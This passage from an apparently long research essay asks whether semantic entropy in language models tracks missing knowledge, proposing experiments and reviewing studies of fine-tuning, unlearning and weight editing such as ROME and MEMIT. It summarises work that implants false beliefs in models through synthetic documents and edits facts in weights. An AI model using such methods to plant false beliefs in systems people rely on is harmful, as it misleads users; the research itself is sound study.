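2. It rises again after the experimenter removes that fact.
3. More exposure to the fact produces a larger change.
4. Entropy on unrelated questions stays where it was.

Semantic entropy could instead be tracking one of three other things. It might track correctness, and be high when answers are wrong. It might track the question's difficulty, meaning fixed properties such as the subject's obscurity or the form of the question. Difficulty here excludes whether this particular model knows the answer, since that is what semantic entropy is supposed to track. Or it might track general sharpness, meaning how concentrated the model's answers are on all questions, which a change in temperature would also affect.

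| Change | Missing knowledge | Correctness | Difficulty | General sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teach a true fact | Falls | Falls | No change | Falls if training sharpens all answers |
| Remove the fact | Rises | Rises | No change | Rises if removal blurs all answers |
| Teach with more repetition | Falls further | Falls further | No change | Falls further |
| Ask about unrelated facts after training | No change | No change | No change | Changes about as much as the target |
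| Teach a false fact | Falls | Rises | No change | Falls |
| Teach two equally good answers | Falls to 0 | Falls to 0 | No change | Falls |

If teaching a model a fact clearly changes its semantic entropy, question difficulty can't be the whole explanation for that entropy. Asking unrelated questions helps separate knowledge of the fact from a general sharpening of the model's answers, but these questions have to be well chosen. *The Future of Facts* (2026) has a good example. It trains models on invented facts, such as that a drug named Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease, and then asks whether Hoibalbali also cures malaria. A model that answers yes is making the same mistake as one that gives Hull as the birthplace of every poet.

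A model's exposure to a fact is easiest to control when the fact is invented. *How do language models learn facts?* used synthetic biographies so that a model could predict particular tokens only from knowledge it had acquired in training.

The weak reading is not in the table because it implies only that entropy will follow the spread of the answers, and nothing about knowledge itself. It is compatible with every row except the last.

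### A proposed test: teach the model something false

The four predictions can't distinguish knowledge from correctness, because teaching a model a true fact improves both. Teaching it a false fact can distinguish them, because the model learns what it was taught but answers incorrectly. The following design is a proposal, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose a model names a poet's true birthplace, Hull, on 30% of runs and each of seven other towns on 10%, which gives a semantic entropy of 2.85 bits. The experimenter trains one copy of the model on texts that give Hull as the birthplace, and a second copy on the same texts with Leeds in place of Hull. If each copy then gives the answer it was trained on in 95% of runs and a single alternative in the other 5%, with Hull as the second copy's alternative, both have an entropy of 0.29 bits. Accuracy has risen from 30% to 95% in the first copy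 and fallen to 5% in the second.

In that case semantic entropy would be tracking what the model believes, whether or not it is true. If it tracked correctness, it would have risen in the second copy. The result would also count against the strong reading if "know" has its usual meaning, since nobody can know that the poet was born in Leeds when he wasn't. Defenders of the strong reading would have to say "believes" instead, a significant concession because people use the method to catch falsehoods.

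A false claim may conflict with other things the model has learned about the poet, so that its answers keep switching between the two towns. The entropy would then stay higher in the second copy, even after equal training. To find out whether the model had really learned the claim, the experimenter would need to ask about its consequences, such as the poet's home county.

The best facts to teach are real ones for which the model leans only weakly towards the right answer. If the model already knew that the poet came from Hull, its entropy would start near zero and could barely fall. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) avoided made-up facts partly because a false claim about a real subject may overwrite an old fact instead of adding a new one. Invented subjects avoid both problems, but they have no true answer to compare the taught one with, so accuracy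 is meaningless.

### A proposed test: teach the model two right answers

This design, also a proposal with invented details, separates the strong reading from the weak one. The experimenter writes documents about a fictional society with two founders, Vale and Marsh, and mentions each equally often. After training the model on these documents, the experimenter prompts it with "Name a founder of the society."

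A model that has learned this perfectly and has no preference will say Vale half the time and Marsh the other half, which gives an entropy of 1 bit. Further training can't lower it as long as the documents stay evenly split between the two answers. Similarly, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) notes that no amount of extra training data would let a model predict heads on a fair coin with a probability better than 50%. On the strong reading, entropy should drop to zero because no knowledge is missing, whereas on the weak reading it should level off at 1 bit.

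Existing evidence favours the weak reading, though it comes from comparing questions, not from teaching models facts. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) wrote 539 questions in several forms, including one with a single right answer and one that accepts any of several, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The models were about as accurate on both forms, but their right answers had higher uncertainty scores when several answers were valid. Goloburda and colleagues explain that if a model spreads its probability evenly over N valid answers, each answer has probability 1/N and the model's uncertainty is log N, however much it knows.

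This also made the scores less useful. Goloburda and colleagues measured how much the average quality of a model's answers improves when the most uncertain ones are discarded, on a scale where 0 is no better than discarding at random and 1 is perfect. Averaged over five models, semantic entropy scored 0.589 on the single-answer questions and 0.429 on those with several valid answers. *MAQA* (2024), the dataset they built their questions from, had already produced a similar drop, which was larger than the drop on questions that were merely ambiguous, most of which call for one answer.

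Tomov and colleagues prove that no formula based only on the model's answer distribution can fix this. Suppose a model splits its answers evenly between Vale and Marsh. If both were founders, the model's distribution matches the truth and its epistemic uncertainty is zero. If only Vale was a founder, its epistemic uncertainty is 1 bit. The answer distribution is the same in both cases, so any score calculated from it alone is also the same.

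The two-answer test doesn't refute the strong reading if we restrict that reading to questions with one right answer. But then anyone interpreting a value of 1 bit has to know already how many right answers the question has.

A model might also learn about both founders and still answer "Vale" every time. Its entropy would then be zero even though it had learned two correct answers. The experimenter should therefore ask the model separately whether Vale was a founder and whether Marsh was.

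Another check would use a result from *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024). A small model was trained on artificial questions whose first digit showed whether uncertainty about the answer was epistemic or aleatoric. The model adopted an answer supplied in the prompt, even a wrong one, when the question was epistemic, but its predictions didn't change when the question was aleatoric. Similarly, a model that is uncertain whether the answer is Vale or Marsh should follow a prompt that names Vale, whereas a model that has learned about both should continue to name either. The two models would have the same entropy before the prompt names Vale and different entropies afterward.

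### What complete ignorance looks like

Removing a fact from a model leaves the answer prior, which is the spread of answers the model gives when it knows the type of question but not the particular fact. These answers aren't spread evenly over everything the model could say. The prior can be narrow or wide, and its width determines how high semantic entropy should go.

Suppose the question is whether an obscure tennis player is right-handed or left-handed, and a model that has never heard of the player says "right-handed" 90% of the time because most players are. Its entropy is:

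−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.47 bits

Now suppose the question is which of a company's eight offices an employee works in, and the model has no reason to prefer any of them. Its entropy is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. The model is completely ignorant in both cases, but its entropy is more than six times higher in the second than in the first.

A fixed threshold can't account for this. Mudgal used a threshold of 1.343 bits to decide when to consult a larger model. Under that threshold, a model that knew nothing about the tennis player would count as confident. A model that had narrowed the eight offices down to three would have an entropy of 1.58 bits and exceed the threshold, despite knowing something useful.

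Small samples also make the estimate too low on average. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) identifies the discrete version of semantic entropy as a plug-in estimator, a kind that tends to have this bias. Eight equally likely offices have an entropy of 3 bits, but ten answers drawn from them give 2.4 bits on average and at most 2.92. Ten answers about the tennis player will all agree 35% of the time, giving an entropy of zero even though the model knows nothing about him.

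The prior can even reverse the direction of the change. Suppose the tennis player is in fact left-handed, and the model learns this gradually:

| Stage | Says "right-handed" | Says "left-handed" | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never taught | 90% | 10% | 0.47 |
| After some training | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| After more training | 10% | 90% | 0.47 |
| Fully learned | 0% | 100% | 0 |

Entropy doubles before it falls, so an experimenter who stopped early would conclude that teaching the fact had made the model more uncertain. In a sense that is true, because the evidence had started to weaken a confident guess. More exposure therefore lowers entropy throughout training only when the right answer is already the model's most probable answer, or when the prior is roughly even.

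After a fact is removed, entropy should return to the value of the never-taught baseline, a copy of the model that went through the same training without the fact, whether that value is 0.47 bits or 3 bits. A lower value may mean that some of the knowledge remains, and a higher value may mean that the removal also damaged what the model knows about tennis players in general. This baseline exists only if the experimenter taught the model the fact, which is a good reason to teach facts before trying to remove them.

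The experimenter also has to compare the models' answers, because matching the baseline's entropy isn't enough. The never-taught model and the one that has nearly learned the fact both have an entropy of 0.47 bits, but the first answers "right-handed" nine times in ten and the second answers "left-handed" as often.

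## Does uncertainty fall when a model is taught new facts by fine-tuning?

A model probably becomes less uncertain about a fact as it learns it, but the same training can also make it less uncertain about facts it hasn't been taught. The evidence is indirect because, in the most relevant teaching experiments, researchers measured accuracy, the confidence a model expresses in words, or the entropy of its next-token predictions (token entropy), but not semantic entropy. These experiments still show what else changes in a model while it learns, and any test of the uncertainty interpretation has to separate those changes from the new knowledge.

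### Overconfidence about strangers

*How do language models learn facts?* studied a small model trained from scratch on biographies of 64,000 invented people. This is pre-training, not fine-tuning, but it gave the researchers complete control over what the model could know. Each person had a unique name and six attributes, such as a birthplace, a university and an employer. Each attribute had 25 sentence templates. For each person, the researchers used 20 of these for training and kept the other five for testing, so the model couldn't do well just by repeating sentences it had seen.

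The researchers drew each person's degree subject at random from a list of 100, so we can calculate exactly how uncertain a model should be when it knows the list but nothing about the person. It can do no better than give every subject a probability of 1%. This distribution is the answer prior for the question, and its entropy is log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. Birthplaces came from a list of 800 cities, so their answer prior has an entropy of 9.64 bits.

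The researchers call the average over all six attributes the no-knowledge baseline. They compared it with the model's loss, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the right answer. A loss below the baseline means the model has learned something about particular people.

The model learned the lists quickly, which brought its loss down to the baseline. The loss then stayed there for a time almost proportional to the number of people. The model began to connect people with their attributes only after this plateau.

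The researchers also tested the model on 16,000 invented people who did not appear in its training data. Its loss on them rose above the baseline soon after the plateau ended, just as it was starting to learn about the people in the biographies, because it had begun to favour particular answers about people it knew nothing about. An ideal model's loss on them would have stayed at the baseline however long it trained.

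Suppose, for example, that a model asked for a stranger's degree subject goes from spreading its probability evenly over 100 subjects to giving 50% to one arbitrary subject and spreading the rest evenly over the other 99. Its entropy falls by about a third, from 6.64 bits to 4.31, even though it has learned nothing about the person. That subject is right only once in 100 cases, so the model's average loss rises from 6.64 bits to 7.56.

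This casts doubt on the prediction that teaching a fact leaves entropy on other questions unchanged. An experimenter who measured entropy only on questions about the people in the biographies would see it fall and might attribute the drop to the new knowledge. Some of the drop would have happened without that knowledge, because the model also became more confident about people who weren't in the biographies.

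Knowledge did make a difference, however. The model's token entropy was lower on average for the people in the biographies than for the strangers, and it gave its favourite answers more probability. The part of the fall that supports the uncertainty interpretation is therefore:

(fall in entropy on taught facts) − (fall in entropy on similar facts that the model was never taught)

If entropy fell from 9 bits to 1 on taught birthplaces and from 9 bits to 6 on strangers' birthplaces (invented numbers again), only 5 of the 8 bits lost on taught birthplaces would count as evidence.

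The questions about strangers covered the same six attributes as the training data, so we can't tell from them whether the model became more certain about everything or only learned to give definite answers about people. To find out, an experimenter would need control questions about strangers, such as where they were born, and about unrelated subjects, such as chemistry.

The researchers call this part of their work preliminary, and token entropy differs from semantic entropy. Averaging over tokens mixes words the model must recall with words that follow almost automatically, such as "University" after "Oxford". But each attribute in these biographies has only one wording, so the main difference between the two measures hardly matters here. I expect semantic entropy would show the same pattern with different numbers.

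The researchers then fine-tuned the finished model on biographies of new people. The model was overconfident about them at first, and correcting this took many training steps. Its performance on the original people collapsed within the first few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing the original biographies back in helped only partly. Entropy on a new fact could therefore start low, rise as training weakens the model's confident guess, and fall only later, as in the example of the left-handed tennis player.

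### Damage to facts the model already knew

With a real pretrained model, an experimenter first has to find out what it knows. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) introduced a sorting method for this called SLiCK. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, rebuilt that study's setting. They put each question to the model 20 times, with three different worked examples in the prompt each time, and sorted the facts into four groups:

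- **HighlyKnown:** the model always gives the right answer.
- **MaybeKnown:** it gives the right answer with some prompts but not others.
- **WeaklyKnown:** the right answer is never its first choice but is not entirely out of reach.
- **Unknown:** it never gives the right answer.

Of 3,530 questions about countries, capitals and works of art, 46.6% were HighlyKnown, 32.4% MaybeKnown, 5.3% WeaklyKnown and 15.8% Unknown.

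SLiCK is a good way to choose facts to teach, but it isn't fully independent of semantic entropy. A model that gives the same right answer under 20 different prompts will nearly always have low entropy on that question. Entropy on an Unknown fact can be high or low, because the model may give 20 different wrong answers or the same wrong answer 20 times. Entropy can fall only on the Unknown facts where it starts high, so an experimenter should sort by entropy as well.

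In the main experiment, Kaplan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts, then tested it on held-out HighlyKnown facts. They counted a wrong answer as a hallucination if the model had answered the same question correctly before fine-tuning. The table gives accuracy at the end of training.

| What they trained | New facts | Known facts in training | Known facts held out |
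|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, on known and new facts | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| All weights, on known facts only | – | 99.9% | 95.8% |
| Attention layers only, on known and new facts | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |

When they trained all the weights on both kinds of fact, accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93% in the first one or two epochs (passes through the training data), while the model was learning the question format. It then dropped by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the new facts. There was no such drop when the training data contained no new facts. Two larger models showed the same pattern, ending at 85% to 86% with new facts and 95% to 97% without them. The drop therefore comes from learning new facts, not from fine-tuning itself.

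Training only on known facts is a form of sham training, and it would also show whether teaching a model to follow a format narrows its answers in general. I propose using the attention-only condition as an even closer control. That model was trained on the same new facts for just as long but learned almost none of them. If its entropy on questions about those facts fell as far as in the fully trained model, new knowledge couldn't be the reason. The control isn't perfect, because training fewer weights might also limit other changes in the model's answers.

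#### Which facts suffer

Kaplan and colleagues also looked for the cause of the forgetting. They invented places, assigned each to a real country and taught these facts to the model. Some names combined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. Training on a million new facts with realistic names lowered its accuracy on held-out facts by 39 percentage points, while the random identifiers never lowered it by more than 4.

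The loss was also smaller when the names were less realistic. With 10,000 facts, replacing pieces of the realistic names with random characters reduced the loss from 10.3 points to 7.2, then to 3.8, and fully random identifiers reduced it to 2.1. Before any training, the model's internal representations of the more realistic names were also more similar to its representations of real cities.

Their explanation is interference. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also shifts its answer about Milan towards Greece, in proportion to how similarly it represents the two names. Training on a random identifier pushes the model just as strongly, but the identifier's representation overlaps too little with Milan's to affect that answer much.

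Kaplan and colleagues measured accuracy, so we can only infer the effect on entropy. Entropy would rise if the model's answers about Milan became split between Italy and Greece, but it would be zero if the model always answered Greece, even though that answer is wrong.

Interference could therefore raise entropy on familiar facts while overconfidence lowers it on unfamiliar ones. Averaging over a control set that mixes the two could cancel out these side effects and make the training look far more specific than it was. Results for familiar and unfamiliar facts should therefore be reported separately, as should results for partly known (MaybeKnown) facts, which were the most fragile. Accuracy on them fell from about 64% to 43% when the model learned new facts.

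Kaplan and colleagues cut the forgetting from about 15 points to 2 by adding a penalty for moving away from the answer probabilities of an earlier copy of the same model, a technique called self-distillation. The model still learned the new facts almost as well. The same penalty could keep side effects small in a test of semantic entropy, but it acts directly on the output probabilities, including those for the taught questions. Semantic entropy depends on those probabilities, so any change in it would partly reflect the penalty.

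### How much teaching a fact needs

If missing knowledge causes semantic entropy, more exposure to a fact should usually lower the entropy further. Liu, Jaakkola and colleagues (2024) varied exposure in *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*. They invented facts, wrote 15, 6 or 1 paraphrases of each, and trained Llama 3 8B on the three versions separately. Their method, Prereq-Tune, stores each version in its own knowledge module, a small set of extra weights that can be attached to the model or removed.

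Next, they trained a separate skill module to answer questions about these facts. It learned to begin answers with "I'm sure the answer is" when the 15-paraphrase knowledge module was attached, "I think it might be" with the 6-paraphrase module, and "I don't know, my guess is" with the one-paraphrase module. They then removed the knowledge modules and asked about real subjects. The model generally used the more confident phrases for subjects whose Wikipedia pages had more readers.

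Liu and colleagues trained the model to express more confidence about facts with more paraphrases, so this result is not evidence that exposure lowers uncertainty on its own. It suggests only that the model has some internal sign of how well it learned a fact, because the questions were the same under all three knowledge modules and the skill module could not have chosen the right phrase without picking up such a sign. The test on real subjects also used popularity, a possible confounder, as a stand-in for knowledge.

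An experimenter could test this directly with the same knowledge modules. Before any training on confidence phrases, they could sample ten answers to each question with each module attached and compare the semantic entropies. Each module would need to include facts with different amounts of exposure. If every fact in a module had 15 paraphrases, that module would also have had more training text overall, which could lower entropy by making the model's output distribution sharper in general.

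Another experiment by Liu and colleagues comes even closer to what is needed, using two knowledge modules with conflicting facts about the same invented people. For example, Mira Telka is an astrophysicist in one and an architect in the other. With the first module attached, the model gave that module's answer to 94.8% of questions and the other's to 6.9%. With the second attached, it gave the second module's answer to 95.4% and the first's to 13.2%. With neither attached, it matched the first module's answers on 15.5% of questions and the second's on 5.2%, which shows how often guessing alone succeeds.

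In this setup, the same model answers the same question in three states of knowledge, and the untaught model is always available as a baseline. Liu and colleagues took only the model's most likely answer to each question, so they measured accuracy but not the spread of answers. Sampling several answers per question would show whether entropy falls by a similar amount for two conflicting facts. Removing a module does not test unlearning, though, because it only restores the old weights.

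#### Facts that a model half knows

The same amount of teaching affects some facts more than others. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) taught Llama 3.1 8B the codes for 800 terms in a standard vocabulary of medical abnormalities. The code for ataxia, for instance, is HP:0001251. The model's most likely answer was right for 2.8% of the terms before training and 71.9% after 20 epochs.

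Before training, they also drew 50 answers for each term at a temperature of 1. They counted the model as having latent knowledge of a term if at least one answer was right. The model learned these terms in 2.9 epochs on average, compared with 11.4 for the others. Among the terms with latent knowledge, those with at least 10% of answers right took 1.0 epochs and the rest took 3.4.

Latent knowledge remained the strongest predictor after controlling for how often the terms and codes appear in biomedical sources. It multiplied the rate of learning by about 2.6 according to the paper's text and 2.72 according to its table, though the effect varied over the course of training. The final accuracies also differ within the paper, with one figure showing 98.4% for terms with latent knowledge and 69.7% for the others, and the discussion giving 100% and 60%. These discrepancies don't change the conclusion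 because the difference in speed is so large.

An experimenter who compares facts taught with 1 paraphrase and facts taught with 15 should therefore assign facts to the two groups at random, or match them for latent knowledge. Otherwise the facts with more paraphrases might be the ones the model already partly knew. Sampling 50 answers per fact measures latent knowledge only roughly, because a right answer with a 1% chance of appearing in each sample would be missed in 61% of such tests.

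Fine-tuning can also change a model's knowledge of facts it wasn't taught. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi trained the model on 400 terms from a second vocabulary, which covers genes, and withheld another 400. Of the 379 withheld terms the model got wrong at the start, it got 22 right at some point during training, mostly terms of which it had latent knowledge. Facts left out of the training are therefore good controls only if the experimenter checks that the model still doesn't know them.

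Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi speculate that latent knowledge helps because the model is already choosing among fewer codes. Measuring semantic entropy could test this directly. They drew 50 samples per term, more than the ten that Farquhar and colleagues used, and grouping codes by meaning is trivial because two codes either match or don't. If they are right, terms with latent knowledge should start with lower entropy. Repeating the sampling after each epoch would also show how entropy changes as the model learns each code.

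### Recitation or knowledge

If training makes a model answer "Hull" nearly every time someone asks "Where was the poet born?", semantic entropy on that question must be close to zero. But the model may have learned only to produce the string "Hull" after that question.

Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) show in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* that there can be a large gap between reciting a fact and using it. They taught biomedical and academic facts to six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Before training, the models recalled 3.8% to 6.0% of a sample of these facts, so most were new to them. After training, recall was 97.4% to 99.8%.

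They then asked questions that required combining two of the facts. In one case, a model had learned that the gene IGFBP3 is expressed in the embryo and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. It should answer mecasermin when asked which drug targets the genes expressed in the embryo. Accuracy on these questions was only 4.6% to 18.2%, but it was 77.4% to 98.2% on questions that asked what two subjects have in common, such as which protein carries both of two drugs. The model has already memorised the answer to such a question for each drug separately.

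Dai and colleagues conclude that the model failed to combine facts at least partly because facts it had stored weren't available at the layers that combine them. They copied the model's internal representation of the subject from one layer to another while it worked on a question that combined two facts. With the best choice of layers, this multiplied accuracy by 2.2 to 6.2. They found that choice by checking against the right answers, so these figures are an upper limit on what moving the representation can achieve.

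Semantic entropy on the trained questions would be near zero for almost all these facts. That fits the uncertainty interpretation if knowing a fact means being able to state it, but not if it means being able to use it. Entropy on the combined questions would be more informative, but Dai and colleagues did not measure it. High entropy on those questions would suggest that the measure tracks usable knowledge. Low entropy with an accuracy of 5% to 18% would mean that training had made the model confident about consequences it couldn't work out.

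Some of the trained questions also have many right answers, so entropy on them can't be interpreted as uncertainty. For example, many genes are expressed in the embryo, but the training question accepts only IGFBP3, so low entropy on it would be a sign of narrow knowledge.

#### Teaching with documents

Training on varied documents can produce knowledge that the model uses more widely. For each of 24 false claims, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, had a language model write documents such as news articles and textbooks as if the claim were true. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The claims ranged from plausible recent events to an inverse cube law of gravity.

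They tested how deeply the models held each claim in three ways:

1. **Generality:** does the model apply the claim in other tasks? One model had learned that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. They asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.
2. **Robustness:** does the model keep to the claim when told that its training contained something false, or when another model argues against it?
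3. **Internal representations:** do the model's hidden states for the claim look like those for true statements?

Models trained on documents did well in all three tests on most claims. Models that had only read the claim in a prompt also applied it in other tasks, but they often abandoned it when challenged. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were fragile even after training on documents, and were still distinguishable from real knowledge in the models' hidden states. Slocum and colleagues attribute much of the trained models' use of claims in other tasks to the variety of the documents, because training on paraphrases alone worked less well.

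When training left out the ordinary web pages and the special tag at the start of each synthetic document, the model tended to bring up the claim in answers to unrelated questions. This side effect matters for specificity because such a model might give more uniform answers to all questions simply by returning to one subject.

Slocum and colleagues' results can't be converted into entropies. Another model judged whether each response matched the false claim or the truth, and they discarded the ambiguous responses, where uncertainty is most likely to show. They report the share of the remaining responses that matched the false claim, but we can't tell from that share whether a model gives the same answer each time it is asked the same question.

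Their gravity example also shows why experimenters should report semantic entropy both within each wording of a question and across wordings. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when asked to find the error in a text that stated it. If it did each of these on every run, semantic entropy would be zero for both prompts, even though the two answers contradict each other. Pooling the answers in equal numbers would give an entropy of 1 bit.

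## What happens to uncertainty when one fact is edited in the weights?

A model's answers usually become more scattered when an experimenter replaces a fact by editing the weights, even if standard tests count the edit as a success. The scatter may reflect real uncertainty between the old fact and the new one, or damage from the edit. Published experiments don't show which, and none of the main ones measured semantic entropy. They measured distances between answers, the probability of an answer, or the entropy of a choice among five letters.

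### How an edit rewrites one association

Knowledge editing makes a small, calculated change to a model's weights instead of repeating a fact over many training steps. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), one of the best-known methods, treats part of one layer as a memory that returns a value for each key. The key represents a subject, such as the Leaning Tower of Pisa, and the value carries information about it. To make a model place the tower in France, ROME works in four steps:

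1. Find the layer and the token at which a change to the hidden state has the most effect on the answer. The token is usually the last one in the subject's name.
2. Record the key k that this token produces at the layer's weight matrix W.
3. Search for a value v that makes the model answer "France".
4. Change W so that it returns v when it receives k.

Reddy and Kuo (2025), in *CaseEdit*, give a simplified formula for the last step:

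ΔW = (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying this change by k gives v − Wk, the difference between the new value and the old one. The output for any other key shifts in the same direction, in proportion to that key's overlap with k. The full method corrects for the keys that the layer usually receives, which reduces these side effects but doesn't rule them out. MEMIT edits many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. AlphaEdit also restricts the change to directions that shouldn't affect other stored knowledge.

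Replacing a fact differs from adding a new one because the model already has an answer. Suppose that answer is Italy every time the model is asked where the tower is, so its semantic entropy is zero. A perfect edit changes the answer to France on every run and leaves the entropy at zero. If the answer is still Italy on 30% of runs (an invented figure) and France on the rest, the entropy rises to 0.88 bits. Entropy can only stay at zero or rise in this case, whereas for an unknown fact it often starts higher and can fall.

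The old fact may well survive an edit. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that masking part of an edited layer in GPT-2 XL, an older model, reverses both ROME and MEMIT edits.

Low entropy on the trained wording is weak evidence of learning here, as it is with fine-tuning, because existing editing methods are designed to produce a single answer (Qiu, Hakso and colleagues, 2026, *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing*).

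### More scattered answers after successful edits

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Hidden Instabilities in Model Editing via Uncertainty Quantification*, made single edits to three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The facts came from ZsRE, a set of factual questions, and from two sets based on Wikidata, one of recent facts and one of false replacements for true facts. To measure uncertainty, they used a method called SPUQ (Sampling with Perturbation for Uncertainty Quantification), which rewords each question as well as sampling several answers:

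1. Write six rewordings of the question, from near-copies to metaphors. One asks for "the sonic architect" behind an album.
2. Sample five answers to each rewording, and use an embedding model to turn each answer into a vector, so that similar answers lie close together.
3. Measure how far the answers to each rewording lie from their own average. Gu and colleagues call this aleatoric uncertainty.
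4. Measure how far apart the averages for different rewordings lie. They call this epistemic uncertainty.
5. Take the mean of the two and calculate its percentage growth after the edit.

Uncertainty grew in all 24 combinations of model, dataset and method. The table gives the range across ROME, MEMIT and, for the two newer models, AlphaEdit.

| Model | ZsRE | Recent facts | False replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
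| Llama 2 7B | 44–57% | 12–22% | 43–86% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36–39% | 12–17% | 49–53% |
| Llama 3 8B | 31–44% | 49–58% | 24–50% |

Four other methods, including ordinary fine-tuning, raised uncertainty in Llama 3 8B by 16% to 87%.

Standard metrics can miss this because they typically check only the first token of the answer. In a smaller test with 20 main questions, 92% to 97% of edits counted as successful, while uncertainty grew by 35% to 54%. Some edits with perfect scores had failed. After an edit meant to change Emmanuel Macron's birth year to 1900, the model still answered 1977 and added that he was not born in 1900. Another edit was meant to teach a model that the basketball player Klay Thompson had changed teams. The model answered "Yes", then said that he had spent his whole career with the Golden State Warriors.

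Human judges also rated the answers in this smaller test from 0 to 5, and their ratings fell after editing with all three methods. Gu and colleagues conclude that greater uncertainty goes with a greater loss of quality, but the ratings support this only loosely. Uncertainty grew most with ROME, but the average rating across the three kinds of question they report fell by 0.60 points with ROME, compared with 0.68 with MEMIT and 0.43 with AlphaEdit.

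These percentages can't be converted into semantic entropy. The closest measure is the spread of answers to a single rewording, but the published growth figures combine that spread with the differences between rewordings. A model that always answered "France" to three rewordings and "Italy" to the other three would score high on SPUQ, even though its semantic entropy on each rewording would be zero.

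Distances between answers can also grow when the meaning of the answer stays the same. One edited model correctly said that the Ming Dynasty built most of the Great Wall, then wrote unrelated quiz questions. If the quiz questions differed between runs, the vectors would spread out, but semantic entropy would stay at zero as long as the judge compared only the answers about the wall.

For Llama 2, the questions based on Wikidata have another problem, which affects the largest increase in the table. In Gu and colleagues' example, the edit concerns Basil Hamilton's siblings, but the reworded questions are about which actor plays a character of that name. The measure then reflects uncertainty about a neighbouring fact rather than the edited one.

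### Confidence that lags behind accuracy

In *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models*, Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues (2025) compared the probability a model assigned to an answer with how often the answer was right. They tested ten models with ROME, MEND (which uses a small auxiliary network to calculate the weight change) and IKE (which puts the new fact in the prompt without changing the weights). They scored the original model against the true answer and the edited model against the false answer it had been given.

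The following figures are for Llama 3.2 3B on false replacements from Wikidata. The average probabilities follow from the published accuracies and the published gaps between probability and accuracy.

| Prompt and model | Accuracy | Average answer probability |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, before editing | 16.5% | 8.2% |
| Original wording, after ROME | 97.5% | 92.3% |
| New wording, before editing | 12.5% | 9.4% |
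| New wording, after ROME | 67.3% | 51.6% |
| New wording, after IKE | 84.6% | 68.8% |

On the new wording, ROME raised accuracy by 55 percentage points but answer probability by only 42. Most of the models became more underconfident after successful edits, meaning that their accuracy rose more than their answer probability, though the gap between the two hardly changed for Mistral 7B with ROME.

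A model can be underconfident after an edit and still be less uncertain than it was before. The average answer probability rose more than fivefold, which is compatible with a fall in semantic entropy. The low accuracy before editing suggests that many of these edits taught the model something new instead of replacing a fact it knew. Strict matching may account for some of that low accuracy, since Qwen2.5 7B scored 0% before editing.

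Hasegawa and colleagues suggest that editing methods stop too early. An edit succeeds once the new answer is clearly more probable than the others, and nothing pushes its probability to 100%. This explanation fits the result for the original wording quite well. ROME normally stops at a loss of 0.05, which corresponds to a probability of about 95% for the new answer, close to the 92.3% in the table. But early stopping doesn't explain why the probability drops to 51.6% on a new wording, where the edit has only partly generalised.

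Reddy and Kuo studied what happens to an edited fact as further edits accumulate. They gave a 3-billion-parameter Llama model unusual facts about household objects, such as that a butter knife is for tightening screws. They then offered it five answers labelled A to E (the old use, the new use and three distractors) and calculated the probability and entropy of the choices.

With AlphaEdit, the probability of the new answer rose from 0.14 to 0.37 after one edit, then fell to 0.33 after 10 edits and 0.29 after 100. MEMIT started higher, at 0.40, but ended at 0.22, and both ROME and MEND ended at 0.23. A random choice would give 0.20, so the later edits almost erased the gain over chance with these three methods.

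Entropy over five answer letters differs from semantic entropy because the model can't give any answer outside the list. The facts are also poorly suited to testing for conflict. A butter knife can both spread butter and tighten screws, so a model may divide its probability between the two uses because both are possible.

### Conflict or damage?

If the old fact and the new one are in conflict, a measure of uncertainty should rise, and the rise supports the uncertainty interpretation. If the edit has damaged the model, the same rise only shows that something has gone wrong with its answers. The two explanations predict different results in four comparisons:

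| Comparison | Conflict | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to the edited question | Mostly the old and new answers | Other answers too |
| Unrelated questions | Uncertainty unchanged | Uncertainty rises |
| Random weight changes of the same size | Little effect | Some rise |
| The same kind of edit for an invented subject | Little uncertainty afterwards | Uncertainty as high as for real subjects |

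Entropy must be reported with a record of the answers. Suppose two edited models each say "France" on 60% of runs. The first says "Italy" on the rest, which gives an entropy of 0.97 bits. The second divides the rest evenly among four other countries, which gives 1.77 bits. The first model's answers suggest conflict and the second's suggest damage, but a value such as 1.2 bits could come from either.

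The examples from Gu and colleagues include both patterns. The answer about Klay Thompson mixes the old fact with the new one, which looks like conflict. But the same edit also led the model to generate an answer in which his teammate Steph Curry had won a championship with the Toronto Raptors, which looks more like damage.

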